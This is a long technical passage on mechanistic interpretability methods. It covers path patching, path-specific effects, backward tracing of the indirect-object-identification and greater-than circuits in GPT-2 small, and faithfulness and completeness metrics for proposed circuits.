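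The third run determines which routes lead from the sender to the receiver. The other heads are frozen, so they can't relay the sender's signal or change in response to it before the experimenter records the receiver's input. The fourth run shows how the changed input affects the model's prediction. The score is the change in logit difference from an ordinary clean run to the fourth run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

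When the receiver is the residual stream at the end of the last layer, the model only has to normalise the recorded stream and convert it to logits in the fourth run, which gives the sender's direct effect on the prediction. If the receiver is instead a head in an earlier layer, its changed output can still pass through any number of later components.

A large score shows that the sender gives the receiver something the prediction depends on. A small score may mean that the sender barely changes the receiver's input, or that it changes the input substantially in a way that doesn't affect the choice between the two names. Also measuring how much the receiver's input changes would distinguish these cases.

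The procedure can also patch several receivers at once, but it then ignores their influence on one another. It records each receiver's input while all other heads are frozen, so the input recorded for a receiver in layer 10 doesn't reflect changes to a receiver in layer 9. The later name-copying heads in GPT-2 small depend on earlier ones. To include that dependence, Wang and colleagues switched to ordinary activation patching when they separated the name and position signals in the S-Inhibition heads.

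Later researchers have kept most of this procedure. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, applied it to GPT-2 Medium, patching only paths between attention heads and letting the MLP blocks recompute. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, used a version on models of up to seven billion parameters. They also used attention heads as senders and receivers, and left MLP blocks out of the search.

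### Queries, keys and values

A receiver can be just one of a head's three inputs. Patching a query or key can change where the head attends, while patching a value changes what it copies from there.

The three inputs also come from different positions in the prompt. At the end of an IOI sentence, a name-copying head's query comes from the last token, but its keys and values for Mary and John come from the positions of those names. A sender that writes at the last token can therefore change the head's relative attention to the two names only through the query, while a sender that writes at "Mary" can change the key or value for Mary.

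Treating the head as a single receiver would combine the effects through its query, key and value inputs, which may have opposite signs. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found two early heads, 0.1 and 3.0, that affect the S-Inhibition heads through both keys and values but in opposite directions. A score for the whole connection would show only the net effect.

When a receiving attention head is split into its query and key, a sender's separate effects through them need not add up to its effect through both, because the score that determines a position's share of attention is a product of a query and a key. Suppose both are single numbers that equal 2 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual. The clean score is 4. Patching the query or the key alone lowers it by 2, so the separate effects add up to 4, but patching both lowers it by only 3.

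### MLP blocks on a "direct" path

Because Wang and colleagues count a path through MLP blocks as direct, their direct effects can include signals that those blocks have transformed.

The small graph shows how much this can matter. Let A and C be attention heads and B an MLP block. The third run, which is meant to measure A's direct effect on the output, sets A to 1 and freezes C at 6, but B recomputes and drops to 2. The output becomes 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, a change of −6. Patching only the edge from A to the output gives −2, and the remaining −4 comes through B.

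The procedure can find an effect between components with no edge between them. If A is the sender and C the receiver, B recomputes in the third run and passes 2 to C. In the fourth run, C outputs 2 while A and B have their clean values, and the output falls by 4. If B were an attention head, it would be frozen, C's input would stay at 6, and the effect would be 0. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes the choice of what to freeze explicit by defining path patching with three sets of variables: senders, receivers and those the experimenter freezes. In the simplest version, the frozen set is empty and the sender affects the receiver through every path between them.

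Letting MLP blocks recompute allows a circuit diagram to show only attention heads. Such a diagram has far fewer parts than one that also includes the MLP blocks, and it can still show how information moves through the sentence, because only attention heads carry information from one word to another.

However, the diagram does not show what the MLP blocks contribute. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed the IOI task well when they ablated any single MLP block except the first, but could no longer perform it when they ablated all the blocks after the first. The later blocks are therefore necessary as a group, but the circuit leaves them out and treats anything they do between two heads as part of the connection.

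Layer normalisation has a similar but usually less visible effect, because changing one sender's contribution also slightly changes the scale of all the others. Recomputing the normalisation keeps the receiver's input realistic, but the patch then affects more than the signal under study.

### Giving each path its own input

The four-run procedure tests a connection between a sender and its receivers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it to hypotheses about any set of complete paths from the input to the output. These hypotheses are difficult to test because paths share components. In the small graph, A has to supply 1 to one path and 3 to another at the same time.

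Their solution is to copy each shared part of the graph until every path has its own copy of the input. Expanding the small graph gives

output = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃

where x₁ feeds the edge from A to the output, x₂ feeds the path through B, and x₃ feeds the path through B and C. If all three are 3, the result is the ordinary clean output, 15. Setting only x₂ to 1 gives 11, the result of patching the path through B. The copying changes nothing about what the model computes. It only makes it possible to give different inputs to different paths.

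Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the method with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path. Suppose a researcher believes that f₁ makes no use of what f₀ writes, perhaps because it reads a different part of the stream. The path through both layers should then be unimportant. To test this, the researcher gives that path the counterfactual input x′ and all others the clean input:

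f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

If the belief is right, the output stays the same. Patching all of f₀ could not test this, because it would also change the second term, through which f₀ directly affects the output.

The same expression can test a complete explanation of a behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list the paths they think matter, feed the clean prompt to those and the counterfactual to all the rest, and check that the behaviour does not change. In the four-run procedure, Wang and colleagues instead replace a connection they think may matter and look for a large change.

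The paths a hypothesis can specify depend on how finely the graph divides the model. Besides separating heads and token positions, the graph can split a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average. The average is the same on every prompt, so patching it has no effect, and a hypothesis can be about the deviation alone. The framework can therefore express mean ablation as a kind of path patching.

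All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered drawing a new one for each path but gave several reasons against it. For example, three components might compute the same function, and a later component might average their outputs. If each of the three received a different counterfactual, the average might not correspond to any prompt, and later components could respond to it in unusual ways. Using a single counterfactual avoids this because the average is then a value that the model would produce on a real prompt.

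A related problem arises when two paths cancel. If f₀ outputs approximately −x, the sum f₀(x) + x is close to 0 for any input, so the two paths together contribute almost nothing. Feeding both paths the same counterfactual preserves the cancellation, but feeding 1 to one and 5 to the other would leave a remainder of about 4 or −4 and make the pair look important. The researchers add that one may ignore such a pair only for the prompts under study, since the cancellation might not hold for others.

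### Pearl's path-specific effects

This method has a precedent in causal inference. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001, defines the effect of a chosen set of paths by deactivating the others. When the input changes from a reference value to a new one, the chosen paths transmit the change, while the others behave as if the input still had its reference value. Direct and indirect effects are special cases of this definition.

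Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their calculation is the same as Pearl's, applied to a system without randomness. The labels are reversed, however. Pearl's chosen paths carry the change, whereas in their method the change goes to the paths hypothesized to be unimportant.

Pearl also showed that some path-specific effects cannot be calculated from ordinary experimental data, even under favourable assumptions about hidden causes. The problem arises from variables that lie on both the chosen path and another one, because they would need two values at once. A patient, for example, cannot have both high and low blood pressure. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this situation exists around every component in a transformer, because the residual stream always provides a route around it. But a language model's signals can be copied,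 so an experimenter can send one value along one path and a different value along another.

Even with full control over the paths, the effect of one path depends on the values along the other paths. An example is the path from B through C to the output in the version of the small graph where the output is A + B × C. Replacing C's clean value of 6 with 2 in the clean run lowers the output from 39 to 15, an effect of 24. Restoring the 6 in the counterfactual run raises the output from 5 to 13, an effect of only 8. The effect is three times as large in the clean run because C is multiplied by B, which is 6 there and 2 in the counterfactual run.

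Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the smaller figure the pure indirect effect and the difference of 16 the interaction between the component and the routes around it. They attribute only the pure effect to the component's own path. Pearl's definition allows either figure, depending on which prompt is the reference, so it seems best to report the direction of the patch along with the size of the effect.

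The direction of patching also affects which components look important in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising on the IOI task. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the counterfactual only exchanged the names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names, as in Wang and colleagues' path patching. These figures are for whole heads, but the effects of patching edges and paths depend on the rest of the model in the same way.

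### How quickly the paths multiply

Testing one hypothesis about paths is much easier than testing every path. The two-layer network above has four paths, because a signal can pass through each layer or skip it. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, so the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small form 2²⁴ paths, or about 16.8 million, with 276 edges between them.

Splitting attention blocks into heads makes the number of paths far larger. At each of the 12 layers, a signal can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 26 choices per layer and 26¹² paths, or roughly 95 quadrillion. This count doesn't distinguish between queries, keys and values, or between token positions.

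In a single test, many of these paths contain the same calculation on the same prompt. Since all the unimportant paths share a counterfactual, a program can compute each repeated part once and store the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. But with their method, the researcher still has to propose which paths matter.

### Searching for whole paths

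Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, developed a way to search for individual paths automatically. Their method, whose name stands for "isolating path effects", calculates how a change at the start of a path alters each component along it, while the rest of the model keeps its clean values. If a changes its output by Δₐ and b is the next component on the path, the change that b passes on is

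Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δₐ) − f_b(x_b)

where x_b is b's clean input. The method repeats this step for each component and adds the last change to the final residual stream. In the small graph, A changes by −2, which changes B by −4 and C by −4, so the output falls from 15 to 11. This matches the result of the tree expansion for the same path. IPE can also remove a path's signal entirely instead of replacing it with a counterfactual one.

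Each calculation involves only the components on the path, so it takes much less compute than a full run of the model. There are still too many paths to search exhaustively, so IPE works backwards from the output, scoring each partial path and extending only those whose effect exceeds a threshold. Brunello and colleagues also considered searching forwards from the input, but the effect of an unfinished path would then depend on every route from its last component to the output. Estimating that effect from gradients worked poorly, especially in the early layers.

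The backward search can miss paths with large effects because it assumes, not always correctly, that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. If two extensions of a partial path have effects of +4 and −4, their combined effect is 0 and the search may discard both. IPE scores each complete path separately, but it still uses summed effects to choose which partial paths to extend.

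Brunello and colleagues compared IPE's results with the hand-built IOI circuit, leaving out the heads that lower the right name's score. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, IPE found 97.5% of the circuit's components but only 47.6% of its edges. They attribute the lower figure to the much larger number of possible edges. Differences in how edges are defined may also contribute, since an edge between two heads in the hand-built circuit can run through MLP blocks, which IPE treats as separate components.

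They also tested IPE on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares circuit discovery methods on shared tasks. The table gives the distance between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's, where lower is better. The last column covers multiple-choice questions.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
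| Edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual path | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On GPT-2 small, IPE with counterfactuals did as well as edge patching. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it did worse on both tasks. A method that estimates edge effects from gradients reached 0.01 and 0.05 on those tasks, so accurate circuits exist in that model. Brunello and colleagues suspect that IPE found too few edges there because the paths it found shared many edges.

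The benchmark may not be a fair test of what paths can add. It requires a score for each edge, so the researchers gave every edge the sum of the scores of the paths that contain it. This discards information about which edges belong to the same path. The results show that searching by path offers no advantage when the goal is to rank edges, but they provide little evidence about whether complete paths explain the model better.

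Computation limits the method more clearly. Lowering the threshold exponentially increases the number of paths and the computation required. Scoring every edge would require a threshold so low that the search would be impractical, and Brunello and colleagues consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

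## Tracing a circuit backwards by hand

A program can patch every path of a given kind, but a researcher has to decide which kind to patch next. Wang and colleagues found it easiest to start at the logits and work backwards. They looked first for the heads that directly affect GPT-2 small's prediction on IOI prompts, then for the heads that affect those, and so on towards the input. At each stage they patched every candidate sender, worked out what the heads with large effects do, and used that to decide where to look next.

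### From the logits to the name movers

The first receiver was the final residual stream, which the model converts into logits. Wang and colleagues patched heads only at the last token, because a head's output at any other position must pass through another head to affect the prediction. For each of the 144 heads, they replaced the head's direct contribution with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names.

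Only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally favour the right name. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so they normally work against the right name.

The researchers chose these five heads by the size of their effects, without stating a cut-off. Merullo and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage when they compared circuits. A fixed percentage is easier for other researchers to apply, but it keeps the same number of heads whether one head dominates or thirty contribute equally.

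A large direct effect shows that a head matters, but not what it does, so Wang and colleagues looked at where the three helpful heads attend. From the last token, an average of 59% of these heads' attention went to the right name, which suggested that the heads copy whichever name they attend to.

To test the idea, the researchers compared each head's attention with its output on 500 prompts. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. But the test used only IOI prompts, and the heads might behave differently on other text.

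They therefore also tested the heads' weights. They took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP block and calculated what a head would write if it attended only to that position. They converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. A head's copy score is the share of names that pass this check. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

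Wang and colleagues named these three the name mover heads. They called heads 10.7 and 11.10 negative name movers because these also attend to names but lower those names' scores.

### What directs the name movers' attention

The copy scores narrowed the next search to the name movers' queries and keys. If these heads copy whatever they attend to, whether they copy "Mary" or "John" depends on their attention, which is computed from queries and keys, not values. Wang and colleagues also set the keys aside, reasoning that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. That argument doesn't entirely rule out the keys, because the key at the second "John" could still mark that name as a repeat.

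That left the queries at the last token. Of all the heads that could send a signal there, patching identified four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers patched all four paths together, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". So on a clean prompt, the four heads keep the name movers' attention away from John, the subject of the second clause. These are the S-Inhibition heads described earlier, where S stands for subject.

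The S-Inhibition heads direct about half of their attention to the second "John". The experiments with swapped names and positions showed that these heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first mention. According to Wang and colleagues, these two signals account for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and their attention to the first "John".

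The position signal from the S-Inhibition heads depends on where the first "John" is, yet these heads don't attend to that token. Some earlier head must therefore have written its position into the residual stream at the second "John".

### Detecting the repeated name

Wang and colleagues next patched paths into all three inputs of the S-Inhibition heads. They found no significant effect through the queries. The largest effects came through the values, where four heads acting at the second "John" stood out. These heads form two pairs with different attention patterns. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", so the researchers called them duplicate token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first "John", which is "went" in the running example.

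Attending to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word is typical of an induction head, which Elhage and colleagues had already described. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Nathan", which GPT-2 splits into "N" and "athan", and later contains another "N". An induction head at the second "N" attends to "athan" and raises its logit. To find "athan", it uses information from a previous token head in an earlier layer, which has recorded at "athan" that the token before it was "N". The induction head's query at the second "N" matches this record in the key at "athan".

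The researchers knew from this mechanism to patch paths into the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John". They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the preceding token, as the mechanism requires. If they had not recognised the induction pattern, they would have had to try every input at every position.

Wang and colleagues checked these roles outside IOI sentences by running the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after that copy, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 were the top two for attention to the preceding token. Since random tokens have no grammar or meaning, these results suggest the heads respond to repetition and order in general.

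Another experiment tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the first mention of the repeated name was in the other place. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the reduction from making the same change to the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its place had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore seem to supply the position but not the name, which the S-Inhibition heads could read directly at the second "John".

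Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token that followed the current token last time, which here would be "went". In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues found these heads with the help of the induction label, but it does not fully explain their role, and they did not work out how the output comes to serve as a pointer.

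Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 were harder to classify. They affect the prediction through the S-Inhibition heads' keys, but their attention is more diffuse. Head 5.8 attends most to the start token and next to the word after the first "John", which receives less than 10% of its attention. The researchers called these heads "fuzzy" but still put them in the duplicate token and induction groups. Head 0.10 did not stand out for attention to duplicates in the random sequences, and the researchers had to examine ordinary text to find that it attends to the earlier mention when a name is repeated.

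### The finished circuit

The table lists the resulting groups in the order in which information passes through them.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | Where they mainly attend | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after first "John" | First "John" | Record which word came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal the repeat and its position |
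| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Word after first "John" | Signal the same by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Second "John" | Direct attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Varies | Copy names when the name movers are ablated |

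The circuit contains 26 heads, 18% of the model's total. Each head acts only at particular token positions, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Its size depends partly on judgement. Wang and colleagues included the eight backup heads because their effects exceeded 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

The researchers stopped tracing the circuit at heads whose roles require little more than the identity and order of the tokens, and left the MLP blocks for future work. They omitted some checks for lack of time, such as whether the weights of the duplicate token heads match identical tokens and copy information about position. They also could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Tracing the queries of these heads backwards did not help, because no head had a significant effect through them.

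Merullo and colleagues later found all the same groups of heads in GPT-2 Medium, which shows that other researchers can follow the procedure on a second model. The groups' roles still needed checking, because the one active negative name mover in GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1, helps the model, while its counterparts in GPT-2 small hinder it. Head 19.1 helps by attending only to the second "John" and lowering the score of "John". It also had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference.

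The original circuit is now so well known that a language model quoted in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) listed many of its heads from memory, though it wrongly included head 7.6 among the S-Inhibition heads.

### Refining an explanation of induction

Wang and colleagues built up a circuit from patching results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead began with a complete explanation, measured how much it left out, and revised it. They studied induction in a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks.

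They first identified the relevant heads by looking at attention patterns on a text that repeats the name "Dursley". Head 0.0 attends mainly to the previous token, while heads 1.5 and 1.6 show the induction pattern. They then asked how much of these two heads' behavior fits the simple mechanism described above.

To answer it, the researchers listed the paths that the mechanism needs. They gave those paths the original text, gave all other paths through the two induction heads a different text, and measured how much the loss on each token changed. The average size of this change is the average unexplained effect (AUE). The average total effect (ATE) is the change when every path through the two heads receives the other text. They then calculated

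proportion explained = (1 − AUE / ATE) × 100%

The ATE was 0.702 here, so an explanation that left an average change of 0.351 would score 50%. A score of 0% means the explanation does no better than claiming that the induction heads don't matter. Including every path gives 100% by definition, and an explanation scores below zero if it changes the loss more than replacing everything does.

This study needed no task templates. The researchers used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts, took counterfactuals from other texts in the same collection, and treated the actual next token as the right answer. They could define the paths by position relative to the repeated token rather than by grammatical role. This was possible because they wanted to explain two known heads wherever they act, rather than find the heads responsible for one task.

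In the simplest account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its value only on the token it will copy, and its key only on what head 0.0 wrote at that position. The query and value therefore bypass the first layer's heads. Each of these claims explained between 48% and 65% when tested alone, with the other two inputs intact, but together they explained only 28.2%.

**Adding other heads in the first layer (48.6%).** The researchers re-examined the attention patterns and saw that several first-layer heads attend substantially from a token to itself. Such a head's output contains a transformed copy of that token, which an induction head could use alongside the original. They therefore added paths through all eight first-layer heads to the query, key and value. The paths to the query and value carry information only from the token itself, and those to the key carry information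 only from the token immediately before it.

| Input to the induction heads | Initial explanation | After the first revision |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

**Matching longer sequences: 55.2%.** The key had barely improved, which suggested that it uses information from further back. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw that other heads, especially 0.6, attend to several recent tokens. The model could therefore match longer sequences. For example, after "once upon a", an earlier "once upon a time" is better evidence that "time" comes next than an earlier "a" alone is for the token that followed it. They let the query depend on the last three tokens and the key on the three tokens before the one to be copied, because three was the shortest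 window that worked well.

**Adding "parroting" (73.5%).** By this point the explanation included every path the researchers expected induction to need. To find what was missing, they coloured the tokens of individual texts according to whether patching the unexplained paths through head 1.5 raised or lowered the loss. The loss tended to rise on words that had already appeared, such as "Newport" in an article about music festivals, even where the preceding words gave no reason to expect a repeat.

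They proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler than induction, called parroting, in which it attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur and raises their scores regardless of what came before them. Parroting requires a token's key to identify the token itself, rather than the tokens before it as in induction. The explanation had used the wrong text for the path from each token to its own key. Adding these paths for head 1.5 raised the proportion explained to 73.5%.

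Adding paths tends to raise the score, so the increase alone does not show that the head parrots. But two other results fit the parroting account. Before adding these paths, the researchers had compared two sets of tokens, and their figures imply that the explanation accounted for about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on less common tokens that had appeared before. They also found that head 1.5 repeatedly attends to certain proper nouns, such as "Brazil" and "UFC", regardless of context.

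The score measured how much each revision left unexplained, and visual inspection suggested what to add. About a quarter of the two heads' effect still remained unexplained, even though the model was far simpler than GPT-2 small.

### A circuit that depends on MLP blocks

The IOI circuit consists only of attention heads, and the two-layer model had no other components. Hanna, Liu and Variengien used the same backward tracing in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) to study the year-completion task, for which MLP blocks are essential.

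After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for example, GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. The researchers measured the total probability of valid years minus the total probability of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7%. The counterfactual sentence used a starting year ending in 01. A component that receives this input favours every year after 01, including those between 01 and 32, which are wrong for the original sentence.

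Patching direct paths to the logits had the largest effects for MLP blocks 8 to 11 and head 9.1. An MLP block at the last token has no direct access to the earlier position of the starting year, so some attention head must move that information to the last token. The researchers searched for that head by tracing backwards through the blocks.

They found that MLP 11 depends mainly on the three earlier MLPs. MLP 10 affects the prediction both directly and through MLP 11, so they patched both routes together when looking for its inputs. They then found that MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. They postponed tracing the heads themselves, because each head's queries, keys and values would need a separate search. When they later traced the heads, they concentrated on the values and set the queries aside.

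Hanna and colleagues interpreted the components using the logit lens, which converts each one's output directly into scores for the vocabulary. The heads most strongly favour the starting year, which suggests they carry it to the last token. MLP blocks 9 and 10 favour the years after it, and MLP 11 favours roughly the next 50. MLP 8 shows no such pattern and works mainly through the later blocks. Patching its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the other blocks lowered it by 39%.

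When the researchers gave the counterfactual input to everything outside the circuit, the probability difference was still 72.7%, about nine-tenths of its original value. They could not fully explain how the blocks compare the numbers. No single neuron in MLP 10 makes the comparison, but the combined output of its ten most important neurons roughly does. All the final experiments could run in under 24 hours on one GPU, so computing time was not the main obstacle to this kind of analysis.

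The interpretability company Goodfire later revisited the task with a method that avoids most of the patching. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company's researchers trained a separate network to reproduce the output of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then traced which features most affected the prediction for a war that began in 1711.

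They found features that favour later years, but the results were less tidy than those of Hanna and colleagues. One of the most influential features favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, while another affected the prediction only when the starting year ended in 11. The researchers suspect that choosing features from a single prompt may have brought in some irrelevant ones. The newer method reduced the work of finding candidate parts, but the researchers still selected by hand which features to interpret and had to work out what those features did.

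### Adding heads greedily

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that forming hypotheses by inspection is laborious, so they tried a simple alternative, a greedy search, on the task in which GPT-2 small continues "The organization estimates that [N]-". They had already measured how much the predictions change when each head's output comes from a prompt with a different number. A program can rank the heads by this effect and add them to a proposed circuit one at a time, starting with the largest effect. At each step, every head outside the circuit receives the prompt with the other number.

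The first two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, recovered 72.8% of the behaviour by the researchers' measure, and eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. The search did not use attention patterns or copy scores, and did not require choosing a receiver. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues present it as a starting point to refine and expect more advanced searches to do better.

One weakness is that the ranking considers each head separately, so it can miss heads that duplicate one another's work.

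A greedy search also works better on some tasks than others. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) applied one to the choice between verb forms such as "walk" and "walks" after a subject. The search ranked heads by their individual effects and kept only those that improved the circuit's accuracy. For a single named subject, a circuit of 12 heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.70 for the full model. For plural subjects, a circuit of 23 heads reached only 0.53, barely better than guessing, while the full model reached 0.88. With several grammatical variations combined, the circuit grew to 125 heads and still reached only 0.80, against 1.00 for the full model.

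Africa cautions against reading much into the poor scores, because the search may have missed heads that matter only in combination. The search can also leave out heads that work against the right answer, like the negative name movers, because including them doesn't improve accuracy. These heads are still part of how the model reaches its prediction.

A greedy search yields only a list of heads, even when it works well. The 98.0% on the number task does not show whether the eight heads carry the number, compare it with others or favour round ones. The top two, heads 9.1 and 8.8, are also in the greater-than circuit, where they appear to bring the starting year to the last token. They may do the same with N, since the model predicts at the hyphen and can get the number there only through attention. Confirming this would require the kinds of tests that Wang and colleagues used on the name movers.

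## Testing a proposed circuit

The circuit found by the greedy search has a faithfulness score of 98.0% on the number task, meaning that 98.0% of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit receives a counterfactual prompt.

To run a circuit in this way, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, build each component's input from its incoming edges. For a component v,

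input to v = Σ [iₑzᵤ + (1 − iₑ)z′ᵤ]

where the sum runs over every edge e from an earlier component u to v. The switch iₑ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't, and z′ᵤ is u's output on the counterfactual prompt. The value zᵤ is u's output in the current run, which can differ from its ordinary clean output because u may itself have received some counterfactual inputs. With every edge in the circuit, this is a clean run of the full model, and with none it is a counterfactual run.

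Those two runs mark the ends of the scale, as they do when scoring a single patch. If the full model scores b on the clean prompts and b′ on the counterfactual ones, and the circuit scores m, then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Suppose the score is the logit difference, with b = 3.5 and b′ = 0. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.8 then has a faithfulness of 80%. Wang and colleagues left out b′ and compared the circuit directly with the full model. Their IOI circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so they reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

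A circuit's faithfulness can also exceed 100%. Suppose that a model's helpful heads add 7 to the logit difference and its harmful heads subtract 3.5, leaving 3.5. A circuit with 60% of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads has a logit difference of 4.2 and a faithfulness of 120%. With only half of the helpful contribution, it would score exactly 100% despite being incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Using KL divergence helps, but it also penalises changes unrelated to the task. Hanna and colleagues address the problem during edge selection by ranking edges by the absolute size of their effects.

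The circuit's size matters too, because the whole model always recovers 100% of the performance. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit that recovers 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than one that recovers 90% with 10%.

### Completeness and minimality

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. A researcher who found only C₁ would measure perfect faithfulness, yet the model uses both. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when they lose the same heads. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit, and K any set of heads in the circuit. Then

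incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. In the example, choosing all of C₁ as K leaves the proposed circuit with nothing, while the full model still answers correctly using C₂.

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and then each group of heads, such as all the name movers. The circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's in every case. They then built ten more subsets one head at a time, choosing heads that would widen the gap between the circuit and the model. For one of these subsets the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The IOI circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test. The subsets it failed on mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain what those heads had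 in common.

Minimality is the opposite requirement, that a circuit should contain nothing unnecessary. Removing one head at a time can't establish this, since a head with a duplicate would seem useless. Wang and colleagues instead ask whether, for each head v, there is some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. In the example with two identical circuits, a head in C₁ shows its importance once C₂ is gone. For most IOI heads, removing the rest of the head's own group was enough to reveal an effect. Every head passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference, or 0.04. The test is also lenient, because the researcher can choose K separately for each head to make its effect as large as possible.

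Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the negative and backup name movers and some of the early heads. The simpler circuit had 13 heads instead of 26, yet it was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. But it was incomplete, because the full model did much better than the simpler circuit when they removed the same random sets or whole groups of heads from both. Both circuits did similarly poorly when the sets were chosen to maximise this difference.

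Completeness is still hard to test. Hanna and colleagues note that ablating many sets takes a lot of computation and that it is unclear which random sets are worth trying. Comparing a new circuit with one found by hand is also unreliable, because the hand-found circuit may itself be incomplete.

### Averages and majorities

Cancellation across prompts makes balanced prompts a poor final check, and it can also inflate a faithfulness score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4.5 and 2.5. Both average 3.5, so the circuit scores 100%, although it is 1.5 too low on the first prompt and 1.5 too high on the second. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure allows this cancellation.

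In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the IOI circuit on individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can occur when the full model barely prefers either name. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They suggest that when scores vary this widely, part of a circuit's average score may come from errors that cancel out.

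The order of the calculation matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the percentage. In the two-prompt example this gives 100%, but calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 250%, which average 162.5%. Miller and colleagues got a substantially higher IOI score when they averaged the per-prompt percentages.

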